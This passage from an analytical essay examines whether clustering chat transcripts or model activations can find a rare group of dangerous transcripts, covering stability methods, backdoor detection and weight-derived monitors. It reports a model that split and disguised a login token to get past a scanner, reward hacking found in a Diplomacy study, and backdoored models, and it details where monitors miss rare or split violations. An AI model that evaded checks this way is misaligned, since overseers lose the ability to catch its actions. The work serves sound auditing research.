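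*Fast and interpretable consensus clustering via minipatch learning* uses tiny subsamples because repeatedly clustering large ones takes too much computation. The method was designed for data with tens of thousands of cells and genes, and it adapts its sampling to save time and identify which genes matter. 30,000 cells form 450 million pairs, about a thousandth of the number in the log, so small subsamples can fill much more of the matrix.

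### Why a wrong clustering can be stable

*A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) analyzes stability for very large samples and an algorithm that always finds the clustering that minimizes its objective function. Instability falls to zero as the samples grow if the whole population has a single best clustering, but clusterings of different samples keep disagreeing if symmetry in the data makes several equally good. Both results hold whether or not k equals the number of real groups.

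The first result holds because a clustering's objective value on a large sample is close to its value on the population, so the best clustering of the sample must be close to the unique best clustering of the population. The best clusterings of any two large samples are both close to that one, and therefore to each other.

Suppose three tight groups of equal size lie on a line at 0, 4 and 10, and k is set to 2. Merging the groups at 0 and 4 puts their items at a squared distance of 4 from their shared centre, compared with 9 for merging the groups at 4 and 10. The clustering therefore merges the groups at 0 and 4 in every large sample, so it is perfectly stable but has the wrong number of clusters. If the middle group is at 5 instead, both mergers give the same squared distance, and random variation in the sample determines which one occurs. The clustering is then unstable, although the number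 of groups and k are unchanged.

A tiny change can also make an unstable clustering stable. Ben-David and colleagues spread data evenly over two intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, and set k to 3. When the intervals hold equal amounts of data, using the extra centre to divide either one is equally good, so the result is unstable. If the second interval holds slightly more data, dividing it is always better, and the result is stable. They conclude that stability is not well suited to choosing the number of clusters.

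Later work by Ohad Shamir and Naftali Tishby, which von Luxburg reviews, gets some useful information from how fast the instability disappears as the sample size n grows. Even when the best clustering is unique, its boundaries move a little from sample to sample, and items near them switch clusters. This switching shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. It tends to be greater when the boundaries run through crowded regions, as they do when k is too large and the algorithm has to split real groups. If k is correct or too small, the boundaries tend to run through the gaps between groups, and the clustering is stable.

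So an auditor can use stability to detect groups that k-means has divided, but not reliably to detect groups it has merged. This matters because k-means hides a small dangerous group by merging it with other data. The $1/\sqrt{n}$ scaling also means that, for a fixed k, increasing the draws from 10,000 transcripts to a million would cut this kind of instability to about a tenth, even if the clusters were no better. Whether a clustering passes a fixed threshold, such as 95% agreement, therefore depends partly on sample size.

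### Do random starts make stability more useful?

Von Luxburg thinks the most pessimistic version of the theory, in which every k gives a stable clustering, is an artefact of assuming that k-means finds the best solution. In practice, k-means starts from random centres and may reach different solutions. If there is one centre too many, the starting centres determine which group is split. For two well-separated Gaussian groups on a line and a suitable way of choosing the starting centres, k-means with k = 2 reliably finds the two groups. With k = 3, it splits one group about half the time and the other group otherwise, so the disagreement shows that k is too large.

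There is no such result for a k that is too small. Von Luxburg gives an example with three groups and k = 2. When the groups are equal in size, k-means nearly always merges the closest two, so the clustering is stable. When one group holds 60% of the data and the others hold 20% each, k-means sometimes merges a different pair. An auditor therefore can't count on disagreement between subsamples to reveal that groups have been merged.

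The method for choosing starting centres can also lose small groups. It picks about k log k preliminary centres at random, assigns the data to them, and deletes every centre with less than about 1/(k log k) of the data. With k = 100, that threshold is about 0.2%, or about 22 transcripts in a draw of 10,000, so a centre that was assigned only five dangerous transcripts would be deleted. On the full log with k = 10,000, the threshold is about 11 transcripts, so a group of 50 could keep its centre.

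These arguments also apply only to small numbers of clusters, which von Luxburg puts at around 10 rather than 100. With many clusters, the boundary between any two is so small a part of the total that other effects can dominate the score. The running example uses 100 clusters for a draw and 10,000 for the full log.

Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues (2020), in *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off*, add that careful analysts already try to avoid bad starts by running k-means++ many times and keeping the best result. This improves the clustering but also removes most of the disagreement that von Luxburg's argument relies on.

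### Two cases where subsampling picks the wrong clustering

Mourer and colleagues tested whether agreement between subsamples identifies real clusters, using two elongated Gaussian clouds. K-means separates the clouds almost perfectly with k = 2, but with larger k it splits them through their crowded middles. They compared two established stability methods. Ben-Hur and colleagues' method clusters overlapping subsamples. Lange and colleagues' method splits the data in half, clusters both halves and uses a classifier to carry the cluster labels from one half to the other. Both methods' top two choices were four and six clusters, with the first method preferring six and the second preferring four. Random starts didn't correct these choices because the data were not symmetric, so each k had one best solution, which k-means found on every sample.

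They got the right answer by adding random noise to the data instead of drawing subsamples. Noise pushes items across any boundary that runs through a crowded region, so only k = 2 stayed stable. Unlike subsampling, adding noise also keeps all 50 dangerous transcripts in the data every time, which matters to an auditor.

Their other example, which is closer to the problem in an audit, has four groups, one much larger than the rest. With k = 4, k-means cuts the large group in two and puts two small groups in the same cluster, because this gives a lower total squared distance from points to their cluster centers. Both subsampling methods chose k = 4. This would count as a success on a benchmark, since there are four true groups, but the k = 4 clustering matched those groups least well of the clusterings Mourer and colleagues compared, which had two to five clusters. Its adjusted Rand index,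 which is about 0 for random clusterings and 1 for a perfect match, was 0.58, compared with 0.92 for k = 3.

Mourer and colleagues' own method, Stadion, correctly selected k = 3. It raises a clustering's score if the clustering stays the same under noise, then clusters each cluster again and lowers the score if the pieces are also stable, because a cluster with stable pieces probably contains several groups. The selected clustering still merges some groups, since three clusters can't separate four groups. Stadion selects only from the clusterings k-means produces, and this was the best of them.

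If a harmless cluster of 10,000 transcripts contains 50 dangerous ones, reclustering it by k-means with two centres would separate the dangerous ones only if they lay more than about 11 standard deviations away. Otherwise, k-means would cut the harmless transcripts in half. Stadion also weights each cluster by its size, so a cluster of 10,000 affects only 1% of the part of its score that comes from reclustering. Mourer and colleagues advise against using Stadion when the number of clusters is large relative to the number of items.

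Subsampling methods sometimes find the right number of clusters. On 73 artificial data sets, chosen because the algorithms could cluster them well, the method based on halves found the right number of k-means clusters in 45 cases and the one based on overlapping subsamples in 20. Versions of Stadion, which uses noise, found it in 48 to 56. These results suggest that noise is the better way to test a clustering, but they measure only whether a method finds the right k, not whether it finds every group.

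### Stable clusters in data without groups

Clusterings of different subsamples can also agree when the data has no real clusters. Ben-David and colleagues show this for data spread evenly along a line. With k = 3, the best solution cuts the line into three equal pieces. Each value of k has exactly one best solution, so every value looks stable when the samples are large enough.

An evenly filled square is more misleading because it seems to have a particular number of clusters. With k = 2, a vertical cut and a horizontal cut are equally good, so the clusters differ between samples. With k = 4, the best solution divides the square into quadrants, and the clusters are similar in every sample. An analyst who compared the two results might conclude that the data has four groups, when the four clusters only reflect the square's corners.

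In *M3C*, John, Watson and colleagues (2020) found the same kind of error in consensus clustering. They simulated data from a single group and clustered it with k from 2 to 10. The consensus matrices looked more stable as k increased. The share of pairs with an intermediate consensus index, which is meant to be lowest at the correct k, was lowest at 10, the largest value they tried.

Monti and colleagues also tested their method on structureless data, and their consensus matrix showed no convincing clusters. But they used hierarchical clustering, which starts with single items and repeatedly joins the closest clusters. On the structureless data, it put most items in one large cluster and left a few on their own. K-means tends to divide such data into more equal pieces, so a test that works with one algorithm may give misleading results with the other.

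This matters for chat logs because Tamkin and colleagues describe conversations in Clio as lying on a continuous manifold. Suppose requests for help with code range gradually from fixing errors to writing new programs. Large samples could agree closely on where to divide these requests even though there is no gap there, so the agreement would not show that the requests form separate groups.

The samples could just as easily disagree, because k-means with thousands of centres on a continuous cloud of points has many solutions of nearly equal quality, and different starts will lead to different ones. Low stability would then mean only that the borders were arbitrary, and the log could still contain a tight, dangerous group.

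Some biologists still treat stability as evidence of real classes. *Immunoproteomic insights into inflammatory diseases of the critically endangered black rhinoceros* calls consensus clustering the most robust and objective of the methods tested. The method divided 80 blood samples into two stable clusters of 44 and 36. The clusters had no significant association with subspecies, sex, age class or the health reported by the animals' managers. The clusters may reflect some other biological difference, as the researchers believe. But a single elongated cloud of samples would also split into two stable halves, so stability doesn't show that the clusters are real classes.

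### Comparing with a structureless reference

A sensible response is to measure how stable the clusters would be if the data had no groups. Von Luxburg describes doing this by clustering artificial data without groups or by shuffling the cluster labels at random. The analyst then divides the real instability by this baseline instability, because instability changes with the number of clusters, k, even in data without groups.

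John and colleagues turn the comparison into a statistical test. Their software, M3C, simulates many data sets from a single Gaussian group, keeping the correlations between genes found in the real data. It runs consensus clustering on each one to measure how stable the result tends to be at each k when there are no clusters. If the clustering of the real data is much more stable than that of the simulations at some k, M3C rejects the hypothesis that the real data come from a single Gaussian group.

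They applied this to seven published data sets. In two of them, M3C found no significant evidence of any clusters, although the original researchers had reported seven subtypes in each:

| Data | Published subtypes | Lowest p-value at any k |
|---|---|---|
| Lupus | 7 | 0.15 |
| Breast cancer | 7 | 0.27 |

A p-value of 0.15 means that data from a single group would look at least this clustered about 15% of the time. The claim of seven subtypes therefore lacks statistical support, although subtypes may still exist. The other five data sets had significant structure, but M3C selected the published number of clusters in only one.

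An auditor could run a similar comparison by simulating embeddings with the same average and correlations as the real ones. This would guard against treating agreement that any smooth cloud would produce as evidence of real clusters. It would not show that the clusters had gaps between them, because the test only checks whether the data fit a single Gaussian cloud, and a continuous cloud with a curved or lopsided shape might not fit either.

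We would also learn almost nothing from the result about the 50 dangerous transcripts. A chat log contains poems, tax questions and computer code, so we would already expect to reject a single Gaussian cloud. Only 0.01% of all pairs in the log include a dangerous transcript, so the group could barely change the share of pairs with a middling index. If the group is missing from every draw, it can't change the result at all.

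### Testing whether one cluster is separate

Other tests check whether a particular division is real. SigClust measures how much splitting the data in two reduces the sum of squared distances, then compares this with the reduction in data simulated from a single Gaussian distribution. M3C also uses SigClust to compare pairs of clusters after choosing k.

*Molecular Subsets in the Gene Expression Signatures of Scleroderma Skin* used both SigClust and consensus clustering. SigClust found five significant clusters at a threshold of 0.001. Four were major groups of samples, and the fifth consisted of samples from one patient. It is encouraging that such a small cluster passed the test, but a significant cluster still needs interpretation. In a log, the equivalent might be one customer who writes in an unusual but harmless way.

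The test works less well when a group is tiny compared with its neighbour. Even when the 50 dangerous transcripts are 10 standard deviations from a harmless cluster of 10,000, separating the two reduces the sum of squares less than cutting the harmless cluster in half does. A test based on this reduction would not show the separation to be unusual, even if it were given exactly the right 50 transcripts. It has the same bias towards large clusters as k-means because it uses the same sum.

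Finer clusters make the comparison fairer but require many more tests. With 10,000 clusters and one test per cluster at a threshold of 0.05, an auditor should expect up to 500 false alarms. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5%, the auditor would need a threshold of about 0.000005 for each test, which makes it harder for a small or loose group to pass. The auditor can also test only the clusters that were found, so a group missing from every draw is never tested.

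### Scoring each cluster separately

A single score for the whole clustering can hide large differences between clusters. Hennig's *Cluster-wise assessment of cluster stability* (2007) points out that one clustering can contain both very stable and extremely unstable clusters, and proposes a score for each. It uses the Jaccard overlap, which for an original cluster C and a new cluster D is

$$J(C,D)=\frac{|C\cap D|}{|C\cup D|}$$

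The overlap between two clusters is the number of items in both divided by the number in at least one. To measure the stability of a cluster C, the analyst finds the cluster in each resampled data set that overlaps most with C, then averages these overlaps. If C has 50 transcripts, and its best match contains 40 of them and 10 others, the overlap is 40/60, or 0.67. R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling* describes free software that does this, and can resample by taking random subsets, drawing items with replacement, moving items slightly, or replacing some items with noise.

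For an auditor, this is the most useful of the three replies, because a cluster of 50 gets its own score instead of counting for 0.005% of an overall score. Suppose a clustering of the full log contains a suspicious cluster of 50 transcripts. If similar clusters keep appearing in 80% subsamples, each with about 40 of the original members, the cluster is probably not an accident of one run of k-means, and a reviewer would have good reason to read it closely.

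With 1% draws, the score would be useless for this cluster. About 61% of draws contain none of its members, so there is nothing to compare. About 31% contain exactly one, and if k-means puts that transcript in a cluster with 99 others, the overlap is 1/100. Even if this cluster were tight, it would look extremely unstable because it is small, and an auditor who discarded clusters with low scores would discard it.

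The score also depends on whether the original clustering isolated the group. If the 50 are inside a household chemistry cluster of 10,050, they can affect only that cluster's score. Even if all 50 left in every resample and the other 10,000 stayed, the overlap would be 10,000/10,050, or 0.995. The auditor would see that excellent score, with no separate score for the group.

### Could a better stability score detect the missing group?

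Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) show that, without strong assumptions about the data, there can be no general guarantee that the stability measured on finite samples is close to the true stability. Even a perfect guarantee would cover only stability, so subsamples could still agree on a cluster that merges distinct groups.

Two logs are identical except that the first contains the 50 dangerous transcripts and the second has 50 ordinary ones in their place. If an auditor takes three random draws of 10,000 from the first log, there is a 22% chance that none of them includes a dangerous transcript. In that case, the same draws could have come from the second log, so the auditor could not use any score calculated from them to tell which log they came from.

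Ten draws reduce that chance to below 1%, but there is still a 99.85% chance that no single draw will include five dangerous transcripts. The few that do appear are scattered among the draws, and k-means will usually put these isolated transcripts in harmless clusters. The ten clusterings can then agree almost as well as they would for a clean log, because nearly all of them lack a cluster of dangerous transcripts.

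## What changes when the data are activations?

The calculations so far use one embedding per transcript. An auditor with access to the model can cluster its activations instead, but first has to choose which activations to use and how to scale them. A bad choice can hide the 50 dangerous transcripts even if the activations distinguish them from the rest.

### Which layer, and which tokens

The best layer to use differs between models. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two models to answer some questions with a faulty rule, then tried to detect those answers from the activations. On addition problems, one detector worked best at layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and at layer 25 of Mistral 7B. They could compare layers because they knew which answers came from the faulty rule. An auditor looking for unknown behaviour has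 no such labels, and may have to cluster several layers and read the cluster titles for each.

Clustering every token takes a lot of storage. A million transcripts of 1,000 tokens give a billion activations per layer. At 4,096 numbers per activation and two bytes per number, they take up about 8 terabytes. Clustering tokens also makes the dangerous behaviour a smaller share of the data. The 50 affected transcripts are one in 20,000, but if the behaviour affects 20 tokens in each, it accounts for only one token in a million. A random draw of 10,000 tokens would include 0.01 affected tokens on average.

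Averaging the activations in each transcript reduces the data to 8 gigabytes but dilutes the behaviour's effect. If the behaviour shifts the activations of 20 tokens out of 1,000, the average shifts only 2% as far. Differences in topic shrink much less, because a topic affects most of the tokens in a transcript.

The auditor could also take activations at one fixed point, such as just before the model acts, but some points are much more informative than others. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that reasons in words before each move through a grid. They trained classifiers to predict the agent's position from its activations. Predictions were right to within one cell 95.5% of the time using activations from the last three tokens before the reasoning, but only 60.8% of the time using those from the last three tokens of the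 reasoning.

### A few very large coordinates

In many language models, a few activation values are enormous. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found some that were 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and their values barely change with the input. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) defines a model as having massive activations if its largest activation value exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still describes them as pervasive, and traces them to a single coordinate in the input to one block of the network.

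A very large value in one coordinate can dominate the distances between tokens. Suppose each of 4,096 coordinates varies with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two ordinary tokens then averages 8,192. If the first token of each transcript has a value of 1,000 in a coordinate where other tokens have about 0, that coordinate alone adds about a million to the squared distance between a first token and any other token. K-means with a few centres would then mostly separate first tokens from the rest.

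Averaging over the transcript doesn't solve this. The large value contributes 10 to the average of a 100-token transcript and 1 to the average of a 1,000-token transcript, so it adds 81 to the squared distance between the two averages. If the tokens vary independently, all the other coordinates together add only about 45. The clusters would then partly reflect transcript length. Leaving out the few tokens with the large values avoids the problem.

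Centring subtracts each coordinate's average, which removes large values that all the vectors share. It matters most for cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Two vectors that both have 1,000 in the same coordinate have a cosine similarity of about 0.996 even if their other coordinates are unrelated. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compares tokens only by whether each coordinate is positive or negative, but it still needs centring because coordinates that are positive for most of the vocabulary would otherwise dominate the comparison.

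Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation is also fairly safe for a small group. If the 50 dangerous transcripts lie 8 standard deviations away in one coordinate, they raise its variance by only 0.3%, so the division barely shrinks the gap.

The same fact makes principal component analysis (PCA) risky. PCA keeps the directions in which the data vary most, so it won't keep a direction just because the group raises its variance by 0.3%. With 4,096 equally noisy directions and a million transcripts, the group would have to lie about 36 standard deviations away for PCA to pick out its direction.

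Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) show the effect in *Watch the Weights* with a backdoored model, which complies with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret trigger. PCA separated 313 prompts containing the trigger from 626 others, but failed when only 10 prompts contained it. Those 10 were still 1.6% of the data, more than 300 times the share in the running example.

### Drawing 256 of 4,096 coordinates

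When sketch and validate draws coordinates, every draw keeps all 50 dangerous transcripts but separates them less clearly from the rest. If the behaviour shifts every coordinate by δ, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the distance between the average dangerous and the average harmless activation is

$$D=\delta\sqrt{d}$$

where d is the number of coordinates. With δ = 1/8, the distance is 8 standard deviations in all 4,096 coordinates but only 2 in a draw of 256. At 8, a boundary halfway between the averages puts 0.003% of harmless transcripts on the wrong side. At 2, it puts 16% there. (Two standard deviations would exceed the k-means threshold of 1.4 for a log with 10,000 clusters, but not the 3.7 for 1,000 clusters.)

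The result is very different if the shift is concentrated in fewer coordinates. The table compares a draw with random projection onto 256 mixtures of all the coordinates. In every row the full separation is 8:

| Where the shift is | Separation in a draw of 256 coordinates | Separation after random projection |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 coordinates, 1/8 in each | 2 | About 2 |
| 16 coordinates, 2 in each | 0 in 36% of draws, 2 in 38%, at least 2.8 in 26% | About 2 |
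| One coordinate | 0 in 15 draws out of 16, 8 in the other | About 2 |

The average squared separation is 4 in every case. Random projection gives nearly the same separation every time, whereas drawing coordinates gives a separation that varies from draw to draw. Traganitis and colleagues consider random projection less flexible because its mixtures ignore the data. For an auditor, ignoring the data is partly an advantage, since no behaviour can fall entirely outside the mixtures. But if a separation of 2 standard deviations is too small, random projection fails every time, while one coordinate draw in 16 would show a single-coordinate shift at full strength.

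The auditor needs 47 draws for a 95% chance of including that coordinate. Together, those draws contain about 12,000 coordinates, nearly three times as many as the full activation. Sketch and validate also keeps only one draw, and 50 transcripts in a million barely affect its score.

For token-level data, the score could favour the wrong draws. In LLaMA2-7B, 12% of draws of 256 coordinates would include at least one of the two very large ones. These draws would separate first tokens from the others, and the first tokens would stay in their clusters as the algorithm added coordinates. The auditor should therefore deal with large coordinates before drawing. With one averaged activation per transcript, the data take up 8 gigabytes, which is easy to handle, so there is little reason to draw.

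Using every coordinate still doesn't help methods that compare individual items. In the example with 4,096 coordinates, the squared distance averages 8,192 between two dangerous transcripts and 8,256 between a dangerous and a harmless one. Because these distances vary randomly by about 180 between pairs and harmless transcripts are far more common, nearly all of a dangerous transcript's nearest neighbours will be harmless. This is a serious problem for density-based clustering.

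### Does unusual behaviour stand out?

In the experiments by Johnston and colleagues, the model was supposed to answer correctly when the prompt contained certain names and to use the faulty rule when it contained others. The detectors learned what normal activations look like using easy questions with correct answers. They then scored harder questions, with both kinds of names, by how unusual the activations were.

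The measure was AUROC, the chance that a random unusual example scores higher than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. A detector that compares how crowded the data are around each point averaged 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Averages across all the detectors were 0.86 to 0.97 on arithmetic, but close to 0.5 for both models on judging the sentiment of a text.

An AUROC of 0.85 is too low to be useful for a group this rare. If the scores of dangerous and harmless transcripts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 25 of the 50 dangerous transcripts also flags about 71,000 harmless ones. The detectors also learned from trusted examples, which clustering neither requires nor can benefit from.

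Johnston and colleagues explain much of the difference between tasks by how far apart the two kinds of activation are:

$$S=\frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{normal}}-\mu_{\text{unusual}}\rVert^2}{\text{total variance over all coordinates}}$$

No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. A shift of 8 standard deviations in 4,096 equally noisy coordinates gives S = 64/4,096, or about 0.016. So a gap that looks large along the right direction can be close to the limit of what detectors can find when they aren't given that direction.

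### Finding poisoned training data

The best-known successes of clustering activations come from a different problem. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding training examples with a trigger and a wrong label, such as stop signs with a sticker, labelled as speed limits. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed to find them as follows:

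1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Record the activations of its last hidden layer, and separate them by label.
3. Reduce each activation to 10 numbers, and split each label's examples in two with k-means.
4. Check whether either cluster is poisoned.

The idea is that the network reaches the same label in different ways for poisoned and clean examples, so their activations differ. With 10% of a set of handwritten digits poisoned, clustering the activations sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the images themselves. The method also sorted every example correctly for traffic signs with 15% or 33% of the data poisoned, and for film reviews with 10% poisoned.

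These shares are at least 2,000 times the dangerous group's share in the running example. The labels also help, because they divide the data before any clustering, and chat logs have no equivalent labels.

The last step is harder because k-means returns two clusters whether or not any data are poisoned. One check uses the silhouette score, which is higher when items are much closer to their own cluster than to the other one. Chen and colleagues found scores of 0.07 to 0.11 for clean classes and 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned ones. The difference was even smaller in later tests. In *PiDAn* (2022), clean and poisoned classes both scored between 0.08 and 0.14. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), which studied backdoors that arise without an attacker, many clean sets scored higher than sets with backdoor examples.

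Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested lower rates of poison. The results on CIFAR-10, whose training set holds 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, show why the stated rate can mislead:

| Poison as a share of all images | Poison as a share of the target class | Poisoned images found |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91.6% |
| 5% | 33% | 96.0% |
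| 10% | 50% | 0% |

The method clusters one class at a time, so the middle column is the relevant one. The collapse in the last row probably comes from a rule that ignores the smaller cluster if it holds more than 35% of the class. The rule is meant to prevent false alarms, but the method still flagged about 3% of all images in two of five runs on clean photographs.

Tamang's test on chest X-rays is the most encouraging for an auditor. The method found 99.6% of a group that made up one per cent of the 4,708 training images. That is about 47 images, almost the size of the dangerous group. So a group of 50 can be large enough to find if the rest of the data set is small.

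The method had only limited success at detecting poisoned examples in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023). An attacker can also deliberately weaken the separation between poisoned and clean examples.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as mentions of dogs. This could help an auditor, because a rare behaviour might appear as its own feature instead of as a slight shift in every coordinate.

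Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, feed each text to Llama 3.3 70B and take the activations at layer 50. For each of 65,536 sparse autoencoder features, they keep the highest value at any token, so a behaviour confined to a few tokens isn't averaged away. To cluster the texts, they record only which features are present in each one and compare texts by how much these sets overlap, and they can restrict the comparison to chosen features. On 1,000 solutions to school maths problems, ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by subject, such as money or time, while features related to reasoning grouped them by how the solver explained the steps.

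Their test with planted examples is closer to an audit. They added 10 texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. Instead of clustering, they looked for pairs of features that occur together more often than expected:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j)=\frac{\ln\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}$$

Here p(i) is the share of texts with feature i, and p(i, j) is the share with both features. The method recovered the planted combinations. A language model that read the texts directly found them in only some runs, depending on the order of the texts.

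With this score, unlike with k-means, a small group can score as high as a large one. Two features that occur only together score 1, whether they appear in 50 transcripts or in half the log. But to score high, the features must be rare elsewhere. If they occur together in the 50 dangerous transcripts, the pair reaches 0.6, a cut-off that Jiang and colleagues used, only if each feature appears in at most about 360 of the million transcripts. There are also about 2 billion pairs, and some can score 1 by coincidence, because any two features that each occur only once, in the same transcript, score 1.

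An auditor should also check which features are available. Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for only 61,521 of the features, and suggest this may be because the provider had removed many harmful ones.

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu et al., 2026) applied features to agent runs from a model learning to play Diplomacy, a negotiation board game. Just 900 runs produced 6 billion feature values. The researchers picked features that became more or less common during training, and a language model grouped those with similar descriptions. To test a finding, they asked other models which of two excerpts came from later in training, with and without the finding as a hint. The hint helped significantly for 90% of the grouped features, 45% of single features and 21% of findings from written summaries.

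The groups also led the researchers to an unexpected case of reward hacking, where a model earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. This is evidence that grouping features can reveal unknown behaviour. But in user studies, even features that people found interesting could hinder them in practice. The method also relies on changes during training, so it could miss a behaviour that stayed equally rare throughout.

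Both teams used a separate model to read the text, so their features describe the text, not the computation that produced it. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) look inside the model that generates the text. They cluster its sampled continuations by both meaning and the internal parts that contributed to them, and find kinds of continuation that methods using only meaning or only internal parts miss.

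Using features instead of raw activations doesn't remove the problem of rarity. The features that Johnston and colleagues tried on Llama did no better than raw activations. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) groups sentences from models' reasoning with an autoencoder limited to between 5 and 50 features, so that it captures only the main kinds of variation. That suits a catalogue of common reasoning steps, but a rare step is unlikely to get its own feature.

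Zhong and Raghunathan also cite the AxBench benchmark, in which the F1 score of sparse autoencoders fell from 0.702 to 0.239 when the share of texts with the target concept dropped from 50% to 1%. PCA's score fell from 0.695 to 0.038. F1 combines the share of targets found with the share of flagged items that are correct, so it tends to fall as targets become rarer, even if the detector hasn't changed.

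### Reading directions from the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan take directions from the model's weights instead of searching the logs for them. They subtract the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and use singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the difference is greatest, taking 20 from each of two weight matrices per layer. During use, their program records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction, and flags a conversation if any token's similarity falls outside the range recorded so far.

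They tested the method on models with backdoors and on models that other researchers had trained to forget a topic:

| Model | Trigger or forgotten topic detected | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, eight of nine set-ups | 93–100% | 0.2–0.7% |
| Backdoor, the other set-up | 67% | 0.24% |
| Trained to forget Harry Potter | 91% | 1.79% |
| Trained to forget hazardous biology and hacking | 36% | 0.74% |
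| Trained to block harmful content | 95% | 0.90% |

They think the 67% was low because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in ordinary chats. A repeat with other words did much better.

For a small group, this has a big advantage over clustering, because a single dangerous transcript can set off an alarm and the method doesn't need five in the same draw. The number of false alarms is also manageable. If conversations arrive in random order, the chance that the nth sets a new high or low in a given direction is at most 2/n. For a model with 32 layers and 1,280 directions, that adds up to at most about 18,000 flagged transcripts in a log of a million.

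The method requires the original model's weights, and it can only find behaviour that came from fine-tuning and changed the weights enough to appear among the top directions. Zhong and Raghunathan found that political content made up 2 to 4% of the data used to fine-tune the open model OLMo, yet none of the directions they labelled was about politics. The logs still matter because the program can't flag a behaviour that never occurs in them.

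They also tried an open-ended audit on a million transcripts. For each direction, a language model used at most ten words to summarise the 10 transcripts with the highest similarity and the 10 with the lowest. This uncovered habits such as heavy use of emojis. However, the summaries tend to keep only what all 10 transcripts share, so they would probably omit a single dangerous one. A reviewer could instead read the most extreme transcript at each end of every direction, which is at most 2,560 transcripts for 1,280 directions. That would reveal the dangerous group if at least one of its 50 members were among them.

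## Do dangerous behaviours form groups in transcripts?

In the running example, the 50 dangerous transcripts resemble each other and little else in the log. Real misbehaviour doesn't always follow this pattern, and some of it can't form a cluster even if the auditor reads every transcript.

### Four ways a violation can appear

| Case | Example | Can the auditor expect a cluster? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated: many near-identical transcripts | 50 accounts paste in the same harmful prompt | Yes, if the clustering is fine enough and the sample holds enough of them |
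| Scattered: one behaviour across many topics | Agents switch off logging during 50 unrelated tasks | Only if the summaries describe the behaviour instead of the task |
| Single: one event | One agent spends money from a stranger's wallet | No |
| Split: a violation visible only across several transcripts | Several accounts each request one harmless-looking step of a cyberattack | Sometimes, if the steps resemble each other |

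The sampling arithmetic and the k-means thresholds apply to repeated events. If 50 accounts use the same template, their summaries and embeddings will be nearly identical, so the main obstacle to finding the group is its small size.

A scattered behaviour is harder to find. If the summaries record the user's task, the 50 transcripts could fall into 50 different clusters, each with about 99 harmless transcripts, and no cluster title would mention logging.

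An event that happens only once has no similar events to cluster with. At best, it ends up as noise or in a cluster of its own, which helps only if the auditor reads the noise and the single-event clusters.

In a split violation, one account might ask an agent to map a company's network, and another might ask it to check whether some passwords work. Security teams make both requests every day. Even if the two transcripts were clustered together because both mention the company, each would look harmless on its own, so the reviewer would have to notice the combination. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that grouping related transcripts across accounts helps reveal such misuse, but that the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

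How a violation appears also depends on whether the auditor clusters whole runs or individual actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it for using a login token, so it cut the token in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them when the program ran. This is a single event if the auditor clusters whole runs, but a split violation if they cluster individual actions, because each step could look acceptable alone.

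### The abuse that Clio grouped

Tamkin and colleagues describe three kinds of abuse that Clio helped Anthropic find:

- Many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation of the accounts showed that they were coordinated.
- Many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play.
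- Several accounts with a large amount of traffic turned out to be reselling access to Claude without permission.

In the keyword case, a violation split across conversations formed a cluster because the coordination made the conversations alike. This is good evidence that clustering can find what a reader of single conversations would miss. It also caught several attempts that would have evaded simple text matching. But Tamkin and colleagues call the first two clusters large, and the third case involved heavy traffic. They chose all three to illustrate the tool's success, so we can't infer from them how often Clio misses similar abuse on a smaller scale.

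Before the 2024 US elections, Claude selected conversations about US politics and voting, and Clio clustered only those. If such a selection keeps 1% of a million transcripts, including all 50 dangerous ones, the dangerous transcripts' share rises from 0.005% to 0.5%. But the analyst has to know which topic to select. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning that its rules already prohibited, such as writing campaign material.

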